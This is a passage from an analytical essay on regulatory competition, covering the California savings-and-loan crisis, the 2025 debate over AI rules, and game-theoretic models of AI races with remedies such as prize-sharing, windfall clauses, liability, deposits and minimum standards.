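Regulators also differ in how much they want to attract business. Singapore and Hong Kong expect their regulators to develop the local financial centre, and in 2023 Britain gave its bank regulator a secondary objective of promoting growth and competitiveness. Cañón Salazar, Tanaka and Thanassoulis (2024), in *Regulatory stringency as a competitive tool for financial centres*, model two regulators, one keener on growth and the other on stability. In the model, some banks will move to whichever country suits them better and others will stay where they are, but the regulators cannot tell which are which.

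If the two regulators have very different aims, the cautious one does not compete for mobile banks. It expects to lose them to its rival whatever rules it sets, so it sets the rules that suit the banks tied to its own country. The growth-minded regulator then has no need to loosen further, and sets the rules it would have chosen without competition.

If the two regulators' aims are closer, the cautious one sometimes competes, and both may set looser rules than they would have chosen alone. How loose the rules become depends on how far the cautious regulator will go, much as the price in an auction depends on how high the second-keenest bidder will go, because the winner only has to outbid that bidder.

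If the growth-minded regulator becomes even keener on growth, therefore, no race starts, and the cautious regulator may even tighten its rules. But if the cautious regulator becomes keener on growth, both are more likely to loosen. Cañón Salazar and colleagues measured focus on growth from the wording of annual reports, and found that Singapore and Hong Kong were the most growth-focused of the leading centres for most of the decade from 2013. Britain was more cautious by this measure, so its new objective is the kind of change that their model associates with more competition.

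In Polborn's model, by contrast, the most eager actor determines the pace. A cautious bank regulator can stop competing and still have safer banks. Bank regulators also care about the cost of failures, so in the model of Cañón Salazar and colleagues, neither regulator loosens its rules as far as the banks would like. That limit is less certain when others bear much of the cost, as they did in California in the 1980s.

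### California's savings institutions

American savings and loan institutions, or thrifts, took deposits and lent the money to home buyers. A thrift could get its licence, called a charter, from either its state or the federal government, and could switch between the two without moving its offices. California required even its state-chartered thrifts to join federal deposit insurance, so when a thrift failed under California's rules, the federal government bore most of the cost.

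The thrifts' trouble began when interest rates rose. They had lent for thirty years at fixed rates of 6 to 10 per cent, but by the early 1980s they had to pay depositors 10 to 12 per cent. The industry lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits.

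The federal government loosened its rules to keep thrifts open. It cut the capital they had to hold from 5 per cent of insured deposits to 4 per cent in November 1980 and to 3 per cent in January 1982, and relaxed their accounting rules. New thrifts needed even less, so one with $2 million of capital could reach $1.3 billion in assets by the end of its first year. In 1981 the federal regulator allowed thrifts to offer adjustable-rate mortgages, and a 1982 law let them make commercial loans and invest more freely in property.

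California's rules were now stricter than the federal ones, and thrifts left the state system. In *Partners in Crime*, Oshiro reports that 50 of the 93 institutions under the state regulator converted to federal charters or merged with federal thrifts in the 1981–82 financial year. The regulator depended on fees from the thrifts it supervised and lost 68 per cent of that income. By 1983 it had 42 employees, down from 175 in 1977.

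The legislature responded with a bill by state assembly member Pat Nolan, which took effect in January 1983. It allowed a thrift to put all its assets into subsidiaries that could invest in almost anything. Nolan argued that it would help thrifts survive and might persuade them to keep their state charters. Another law abolished the requirement to examine each thrift's solvency every two years. In 1983 and 1984 the regulator received 210 applications for new state charters.

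Many of the thrifts used their new freedom to make risky investments. In a sample of 29 that later failed, overdue loans and property held by the thrifts made up less than 5 per cent of assets until 1984 but nearly 25 per cent by 1986. Between January 1983 and September 1990, regulators seized 77 insolvent thrifts in California, 70 of which had state charters. All five thrifts that had actively supported Nolan's bill failed.

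### How far was competition to blame?

Competition clearly helped to produce California's law. The thrifts left before the legislature acted, Nolan cited their departure as one of his reasons, and applications rose afterwards. The incentives also fit the model of Dell'Ariccia and Marquez. California gained fees and business from looser rules, while the federal insurer bore most of the risk. Californians made up about an eighth of the US population, so if federal taxpayers shared a $1 billion loss equally, those in other states would pay about $880 million.

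But competition did not start the crisis. At the end of 1982, just before Nolan's law took effect, 415 thrifts nationwide were already insolvent, and they held about a third of the industry's assets. The federal government had loosened its own rules mainly because it could not afford to close the insolvent thrifts. Closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the insurance fund had only $6.3 billion. Many officials also expected the losses to disappear once interest rates fell.

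The crisis ultimately cost about $160 billion, according to the FDIC. Ely reports in *Savings and Loan Crisis* that by the end of 2004, the direct cost to taxpayers was $124 billion, and healthy thrifts and banks had paid roughly another $30 billion. Estimates have varied widely. Oshiro used an official forecast of $335 billion in 1990, and Curry and Shibut found published figures ranging from under $100 billion to $500 billion in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*.

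Competition between regulators could therefore have added at most $135 billion after 1982, the difference between the early estimate and the final cost, and it probably added much less. Leaving insolvent thrifts open gave their owners a reason to gamble, whichever charter they held, because they had almost nothing left to lose. Weak federal supervision made gambling easier.

The 70 failures among state-chartered thrifts do not settle the matter either. State charters had probably become much more common by then, and owners who wanted to gamble had a reason to choose one. Oshiro, a lawyer at a public-interest organisation, was arguing that the state was largely responsible. His evidence still makes it likely that California's law added to the losses there, but it does not show by how much.

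The federal regulator responded to California's law by tightening rather than loosening further. It stopped insuring new Californian thrifts for a time and began to limit what insured thrifts could invest in. Because the federal insurer would bear the losses, it had a reason to tighten even while the state regulator was encouraging new applicants.

### How governments and firms compete over AI rules

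AI regulation involves a similar contest, but with more ways to compete. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes a game on two levels. Governments use AI rules, privacy law and intellectual property law to promote their national interests, while companies act strategically and sometimes try to capture the rules.

A country can keep its safety rules unchanged and still compete, for example by letting developers train their systems on copyrighted books. A single level of loosening does not describe this choice well, because loosening some rules helps a country's firms without adding to the danger.

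Lancieri and his co-authors see the main trade-off as between arbitrage, where companies move to the country with the most convenient rules, and fragmentation, where companies have to comply with several countries' differing rules at once. Common rules would reduce both problems, and countries with similar interests may form clubs to write them. But high stakes and differing interests push countries towards isolation.

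The bank models, too, predict that similar countries will form clubs, and they add a reason why a club may stay small. A large AI-producing country has little reason to join, and if it stays outside, members that adopt strict rules risk losing business to it.

Companies can also press for looser rules by threatening to leave. In 2023 the head of OpenAI said the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI rules. In Cañón Salazar and colleagues' model, every bank can threaten to move, but some are bluffing. A regulator that believes every threat will loosen its rules for firms that would have stayed anyway.

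### Is deregulation a winning strategy?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) studies the argument that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a lead will last, that regulation slows innovation, and that racing without safeguards makes a country more secure.

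On the first, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. If rivals can always catch up this quickly, a lead is worth less and restraint is easier to sustain. But a small advantage matters most when the contest is close, so governments could instead conclude that a lead is worth more and restraint is harder to sustain, especially if they expect the first to reach some decisive capability to keep its lead.

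The second assumption is that loosening rules helps a country compete. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, citing research on environmental regulation. One review he cites found that such regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. If the same is true of AI, strict rules put a country at little disadvantage. But even a small disadvantage matters in a very decisive contest, and the environmental evidence comes mostly from industries where no single firm expected to win everything.

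Abiri's third argument is that deregulation harms security at every stage. He expects more cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, easier access to biological weapons later, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control. Only some of these dangers fit the loosest-actor rule. Stricter domestic rules can make a country's networks and media safer even if its rivals do nothing, but a pathogen designed with a foreign AI system could still reach that country.

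This matters for Abiri's conclusion that the only way to win is not to play. If he is right that loosening brings no lasting advantage, each country does best to keep its safety rules whatever the others do, and no treaty is needed. He says governments deregulate anyway because technology companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story. In the bank models' terms, governments give too much weight to their firms' interests.

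### Competition over AI rules in 2025

The public debate of 2025 fits both explanations. In January, President Trump issued an executive order on American leadership in AI and dismissed safeguards as threats to that leadership. In February, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. In March, OpenAI and Google both cited global competition in advising the US government on its AI plans, and OpenAI warned that China was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. In April, the European Commission announced that it aimed to make Europe a global leader in AI, emphasizing competitiveness.

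Governments also tightened their rules or kept the power to do so. Lancieri and his co-authors note that the European Union and other jurisdictions had moved forward with regulating AI, including the large language models behind chatbots. In May the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that without the ban, the country would lose the race to China. It did not become law, so states could still adopt stricter rules.

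California's thrift law loosened the state's own rules to keep its firms, whereas the House ban would have stopped states from tightening theirs. A closer parallel is European banking, where the European Commission defended limits on how strict national capital rules could be. The Commission worried that a strict country would push risks onto its neighbours, while supporters of the American ban worried about a rival abroad.

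American pressure on other countries is harder to explain as a simple race. According to Abiri, the Trump administration pressed allies to adopt similarly loose rules. But in Polborn's model and in Dell'Ariccia and Marquez's, a country gains when its competitors are stricter, so it should want them to stay strict. The pressure makes more sense if strict foreign laws also bind American firms that sell abroad, as they would under reciprocity. The United States may also be trying to build an alliance against China, in which case the allies are not really competitors.

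The models describe responses to a rival's looser rules, but American officials and companies spoke mainly about China's progress and ambitions. A country can advance quickly under strict rules. Abiri cites research by the legal scholar Angela Zhang, who argues that China used tough enforcement against internet platforms to push its technology companies towards fields such as AI. Fear of a capable rival can still lead a government to loosen its rules, as in the models where the weaker side takes larger risks. But that fear is not evidence that the two countries are matching each other's safety rules.

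Speeches and company submissions are also weak evidence of motive. A firm that wants fewer rules anyway has good reason to mention China, as does a politician who wants to help it. The evidence from California is stronger because Oshiro could count the thrifts that left before the law changed and the applications that followed. A similar test for AI would require records of when each government changed its rules or their enforcement, and whether developers moved their work in response.

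A rival's decision to tighten would be the best evidence of why a government had loosened its rules. In Polborn's example with two actors, a government that had loosened only to keep up would do best to tighten as well, at least until the risk fell to its lowest equilibrium level. In the simplified bank model, a government that loosens to raise its firms' profits would leave its rules unchanged.

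## What would make the equilibrium safer

Polborn suggests that coordination or regulation may be necessary, but he leaves the choice of policies to later research. His local test offers a way to compare them, since most measures change one of its terms. A common loosening level can hold only if

[(N − 1)/N²] · απ / (1 + π/N) ≤ ε(x)

For two actors with π = 0.1, α = 3 and a risk proportional to x, the lowest risk that passes the test is 6.7 per cent. The table makes one change to this example at a time.

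| Change | What it alters | Lowest equilibrium risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.7% |
| The winner passes a quarter of the prize to the loser | The gap between winning and losing | 3.4% |
| A catastrophe costs each actor twice as much | π falls to 0.05 | 3.5% |
| A lead counts for half as much | α falls to 1.5 | 3.4% |
| Every level is half as dangerous | The constant γ in F(x) = γx | 6.7% |
| A third equal actor joins | N rises to 3 | 6.1% |
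| The two actors merge | N falls to 1 | 0% |
| A law stops both actors at the 2% level | The levels they can choose | 2% |

When safety research makes every level of loosening less dangerous, the actors loosen further to match, so the research doesn't help until the risk at full loosening is below 6.7 per cent. Research that locates the danger threshold more precisely is more useful, because it raises the survival elasticity ε.

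A government could lower α by buying from both firms whichever is ahead, or by making the leader license its technology.

### Sharing the prize

If the winner must give a quarter of the prize to the loser, winning is worth three quarters of the prize and losing one quarter. The difference is half the original prize, so a better chance of winning is worth half as much as before. Each actor still expects half the prize on average, so its stake in surviving is still 1.05. The left side of the test falls from 0.071 to 0.036, which gives the 3.4 per cent in the table. Each actor's expected payoff rises from −0.020 to 0.014, so both now gain from taking part. With an equal split, neither would have any reason to go beyond the safe level.

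Guaranteeing each firm a quarter of the market and leaving the other half open to competition would have the same effect.

Even a one-sided promise to share winnings lowers the risk. If one actor binds itself to pass on a quarter of its winnings and its rival promises nothing, both have less to gain from winning, because the promiser would keep less and the rival would give up the share it would have received by losing. The lowest equilibrium risk falls to 5.1 per cent, and the promiser's payoff improves from −0.020 to −0.016.

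All this assumes that the winner can divide the prize. Firms competing for profits can share them, but the winner of a war cannot share the victory with the loser, even under a treaty.

### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a pledge by firms to donate much of any extremely large profit from AI to good causes. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits. Bova and colleagues add it to Armstrong's racing model to see whether it would also make firms more careful, and whether they would sign it.

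Their extra variable is donation enmity, which measures how bad a firm finds the donation compared with a disaster. At 0, the donation is as good as keeping the money, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster. The next table applies their formulas to two firms that sign before they know their capabilities, with µ = 2 and an enmity of 0.5. Payoffs run from 0 for a disaster to 1 for winning safely and keeping everything.

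| Share of the prize pledged | Risk, donation enmity 0.2 | Payoff | Risk, donation enmity 0.5 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.58 | 23% | 0.58 |
| Half | 13% | 0.67 | 16% | 0.53 |
| All | 0% | 0.80 | 0% | 0.50 |

A firm that has pledged all its profit no longer cares who wins, so it has no reason to cut its precautions. If it likes the cause enough, the extra safety is worth more to it than the lost profit. These two firms would accept a full pledge if donation enmity were no higher than 0.42. With five firms the race is more dangerous and the limit rises to 0.67, so they would accept even if they preferred a rival's win to the donation.

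Polborn's example gives a similar result. If the two actors agreed that the winner would destroy half the prize, the risk would fall to 3.5 per cent and each actor's payoff would improve from −0.020 to −0.011. At this level of decisiveness, the actors lose more from the contest than the prize is worth to them.

Bova and colleagues propose an assurance contract, which takes effect only if every competitor signs. Polborn's model supports that design because a one-sided promise lowers the risk only if the rival values what it would receive. If one actor alone pledges half its winnings to a cause its rival doesn't care about, the rival's prize ratio stays at 0.1 and the risk stays at 6.7 per cent.

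Bova and colleagues conclude that a firm would rarely want to abandon its pledge during the race, even after discovering that it was ahead. In the earlier example of Armstrong's model, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader had to cut its safety level to 0.6. If donation enmity is 0.2, a clause covering 45 per cent of the prize lets that leader be completely safe and raises its expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.91. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it would be completely safe without the clause, because keeping the pledge would reduce its profit and bring it no benefit.

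The harder problem is getting the winner to pay after the race. A firm that has already won safely always does better by keeping the money, and O'Keefe and colleagues worried that it might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. If two actors in Polborn's example think the winner is only 50 per cent likely to pass on the promised quarter, the risk falls to 5.1 per cent instead of 3.4.

### Liability

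Doubling each actor's private loss from a catastrophe halves its prize ratio and lowers the risk to 3.5 per cent. But someone who would die in the catastrophe already loses everything, and nobody can collect compensation after extinction. Liability can therefore reduce the risk most where a firm's own loss would otherwise be a small part of the harm and the courts would survive to enforce it.

Even then, a firm can pay no more than it owns. In the earlier example of two $100 billion firms with a prize ratio of 1, the lowest equilibrium risk was 33 per cent. A trillion-dollar court judgment would not reduce that risk, because the owners lose nothing more once the firm is bankrupt. If each firm's owners had to deposit another $100 billion that they would forfeit in a catastrophe, the risk would fall to 23 per cent. Reaching 6.7 per cent would take a deposit of $900 billion. *Regulating the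 Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models two competing paths of research and likewise finds that the best form of regulation depends heavily on how large the possible harm is relative to the benefits.

Who bears the loss also matters. In Tan's preemption model, a larger disaster doesn't delay deployment, because both players suffer it whoever goes first. A liability that falls only on the firm that deployed would delay it. With the earlier numbers (a 90 per cent chance of safety and a deployment cost of 9), a liability of 1,000 raises the prize at which a firm deploys from 10 to 121.

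Suppose a court in Polborn's example could impose the extra loss only on the actor with the looser rules, dividing it equally in a tie. At the 6.7 per cent level, each actor could then save about 0.033 by being slightly stricter than the other. No common level with any risk would be stable, not even full loosening, but the actors might keep alternating as the looser one and never settle. After the catastrophe, the court would have to establish which of two very similar sets of rules had been looser.

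### Penalties for breaking an agreement

An enforcer can impose a fine for loosening while everyone is still alive, which avoids the problem of collecting after a catastrophe. Such a fine is a commitment device, an arrangement that penalizes an actor for breaking its word. Suppose both actors agree on a level below 6.7 per cent and each leaves a deposit with a third party, which keeps it if the actor breaks the agreement. The deposit must be at least as large as the gain from the most profitable breach.

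| Risk at the agreed level | Risk after the most profitable breach | Deposit needed, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1% | 2% |
| 3% | 4.6% | 10% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 28% |

Stricter agreements need larger deposits, but if inspectors catch every breach, half the prize is always enough, since an actor that starts with an even chance of winning can gain at most that much by breaking the agreement. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the deposits have to double.

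Firms within one country can leave such deposits with a regulator or a court, but states have no obvious third party to hold theirs. Competitive pressure gives each AI company a reason to spend too little on safety, and *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) examines what makes these companies more likely to cooperate. One substitute for an enforcer is a benefit that the other side can withdraw, as in the pact in *The IAEA Solution*, where the leader shares discoveries and the laggard abstains from a dangerous technology. When technological dominance is very valuable, however, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

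### Minimum standards and outsiders

A minimum standard puts a ceiling on x. If it holds both actors at the level where the risk is 2 per cent, each expects 0.029 instead of −0.020, so both have reason to want the standard. Even a lax standard can be useful. A ceiling at the 10 per cent level leaves the equilibria with a risk between 6.7 and 10 per cent but rules out all riskier ones, including full loosening.

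The difficulty is the actor outside the law. Under the loosest-actor rule, if nine of ten actors tighten their rules and the tenth changes nothing, the danger stays exactly the same. The outsider may also respond to the others' restraint. These are the results when it chooses its best reply to rivals held at the 2 per cent level, with π = 0.1 and α = 3:

| Who has to obey the limit | Risk with two actors | Risk with ten actors |
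|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| All but one | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| Everybody | 2% | 2% |

With two actors, the outsider can beat a rival restrained by the law without going as far as 6.7 per cent, so the law does some good. But the actor that obeys the law expects −0.020, the same as before, and would gain by repealing it and catching up.

With ten actors, the partial limit makes things worse. When all ten are free and at the 3.4 per cent level, loosening further isn't worth the danger to any of them. Once the other nine must stay at 2 per cent, the tenth can nearly triple its loosening, raise its chance of winning from 10 to 70 per cent, and stop at a risk of 5.5 per cent. A much stricter limit on the nine would avoid this. If they had to stay at the 0.5 per cent level, the tenth would stop at about 2.2 per cent.

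The outsider has little reason to join a limit that already binds the others, and regulatory unions in banking have the same problem. In the case with ten actors, the outsider expects 0.011 if it stays out and −0.010 if it joins. If the limit took effect only after all ten had signed, the outsider would sign, because refusing would leave it in the free contest, where it expects about −0.025. More actors also mean more possible outsiders, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that the spread of powerful AI increases the number of actors able to do frontier development, which makes a coordinated pause harder.

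A partial limit is most useful when it covers the most eager actor. In the earlier example, one actor has π = 0.1 and the other has π = 0.01. Without a limit, the lowest equilibrium risk is 6.7 per cent. A limit on the eager actor alone can hold both at 0.74 per cent, because the cautious actor does not want to go further. It also raises the eager actor's payoff from −0.020 to 0.042. If the limit covers only the cautious actor, the eager one still goes to 1.8 per cent and wins almost every time. If the cautious actor promises restraint without binding itself, it soon catches up with the eager one and the risk returns to 6.7 per cent.

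### Verification and disclosure

Inspection makes a standard enforceable and shortens a cheat's lead. As the analysis of monitoring lags showed, its value depends on whether rivals can catch up once they discover the cheating. Inspection can also reduce suspicion, which helps rivals reach the strictest equilibrium, where even a slight suspicion that the other side is loosening its rules justifies loosening too.

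Inspections of a rival's safety rules may also reveal how capable its technology is. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) discusses this problem for tests of dangerous abilities in AI models. The results often track a model's overall ability, so a developer that sees a rival's results may learn that it is behind and sacrifice safety to catch up. The results, the test questions and the methods for drawing out hidden abilities could also help someone who wanted to misuse a model.

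*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives some support to the concern that laggards will develop unsafely, and concludes that policy may have to make safe development a viable strategy under competitive pressure. Telling laggards their position in the race could backfire if safe development isn't also made viable for them.

Disclosure can also make a race safer, but the results of Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it works best when a small lead does not decide who wins. Where a small lead matters more, it would be safer to report only what a rival needs to check compliance. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* mentions reporting when a model passes certain danger thresholds, which would reveal less about the exact gap between developers than full results would.

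### Consolidation

In Polborn's model, merging the only two actors removes the contest and all the danger, but merging three actors into two raises the lowest risk from 6.1 to 6.7 per cent. The case for partial consolidation therefore depends on a different assumption about risk, such as the one in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, where firms spend less of a fixed pool of resources on speed when there are fewer of them.

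They find that consolidation, regulating resources, and adding a cautious public developer can each improve welfare in some environments. Limiting each firm's computing power would slow the race, but it would make the outcome safer only when there are many firms, and could do harm when there are few. A strict public laboratory helps if only the winner can cause a catastrophe, because the outcome is safe when it wins. If the risk instead depends on the loosest actor, the laboratory's strictness gives no protection against a reckless private firm.

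The main objection to consolidation is that a sole developer is careful only if it gains nothing from looser rules. In the earlier version, where the prize grows as rules loosen, a sole developer accepted an 8.3 per cent risk. Rival states, which may be the actors that matter most, are also unlikely to merge their programmes.

### When risk-taking is worth allowing

The actors so far have wanted more safety than they could reach, but *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes races in which a safety rule would leave the competitors worse off. Two teams need W rounds of work to win a large prize B, and they share a smaller income b each round. Safe teams pay c per round. Unsafe teams pay nothing and work s times as fast, but if they ignore safety throughout, they lose all their winnings with probability r. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

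In a short race, the prize B matters much more than the income along the way. Two safe teams each earn B/(2W) per round on average. Two unsafe teams finish s times sooner, so each earns s(1 − r) times as much. The teams do better if both are safe only when the risk r is above 1 − 1/s.

Whether safety spreads is a separate question. A safe team shares the prize with another safe team but gets nothing against an unsafe one. If it avoids disaster, an unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against another unsafe team. When a team is equally likely to meet either kind, a safe team earns more on average than an unsafe one only if r is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, this threshold is 78 per cent, while the earlier one is 33 per cent.

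| Chance of disaster | What teams come to do | Each team's payoff if all had to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Ignore safety | 17% lower |
| 60% | Ignore safety | 67% higher |
| 90% | Follow safety rules | Unchanged |

Regulation is useful only in the middle row. With five teams, that row covers a wider range. Its upper limit rises from 78 to 94 per cent because one unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the others.

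In a very long race, the income per round matters most, and teams can be too cautious. Some teams start safe and then copy their rival's previous move. An unsafe team soon loses its advantage over such a rival but still risks disaster. With b = 4, c = 1 and no inspections, this strategy does better than recklessness once r exceeds 25 per cent, but the teams would earn more if they all took the risk until r reaches 50 per cent. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking when r is between those two values.

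These results depend on the small penalty for a disaster, in which an unsafe team loses only its winnings. Han and colleagues also consider disasters that wipe out a safe rival's winnings. The conclusions for short races don't change, because a safe team racing an unsafe one already had almost nothing to lose. In long races, sharing the loss removes the zone of excessive caution, because a team that matches a reckless rival no longer escapes the rival's disaster.

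A shared catastrophe of Polborn's kind is much worse. If a disaster in the short race also made each team lose ten times the value of the prize, which corresponds to π = 0.1, the dividing lines would fall from 33 and 78 per cent to about 1.6 and 10 per cent. Only small risks would still be worth taking. Counting the harm to everyone outside the race, which this calculation leaves out, would lower the first line further.

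*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares penalties with rewards in the same kind of race. A safe team can slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it or refusing to collaborate, but this also slows its own work. If it can stop the rival completely, safety wins throughout the range where regulation is needed. But penalties can also suppress innovation where the risk was worth taking. A safe team can instead help other safe teams work faster, for example by sharing staff and knowledge, and Han, Pereira and colleagues find that such rewards do not lead to over-regulation. In Polborn's terms, these rewards reduce the strength that an actor gives up by being strict. Few governments, though, would want to speed up a rival state.

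### When weak rules reduce safety

A rule can also backfire by allowing one company to leave safety work to another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The developer sets the product's initial level of safety, and the specialist can then raise it. Each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, because customers pay for safety.

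If the developer and the specialist share revenue equally and there are no rules, each adds 0.25 and the final safety level is 0.5. Requiring the specialist's product to reach 0.49 would lower safety, even though the product already exceeds that level. The developer could then add nothing and leave the specialist to meet the requirement alone. The specialist would comply because it would still make a tiny profit, and the final level would fall to 0.49.

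| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 from the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 1 from the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 from the developer, 1 from the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 on the specialist alone reduces safety, by up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that a requirement on the specialist alone can reduce safety however the two divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. A strict rule on the specialist raises safety, but in this example it leaves the specialist with no profit.

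Rules for both companies can double the level of safety and raise both profits by a third. The companies could not achieve this by agreement alone, because once the developer had done its part, the specialist would gain by doing less than it promised. Both therefore have a legitimate reason to ask for regulation. So do the actors in Polborn's model, who would all prefer a common limit.

The backfiring itself applies less well here. In Laufer's model, the companies are partners in one product and their safety work adds up, so one can do less when the law makes the other do more. Under the loosest-actor rule, nobody can make up for a reckless rival. But the warning still applies to laws that regulate only how AI is used, for example in hospitals. If a catastrophe could begin while a developer was training or testing a model, a hospital's precautions would not prevent it.
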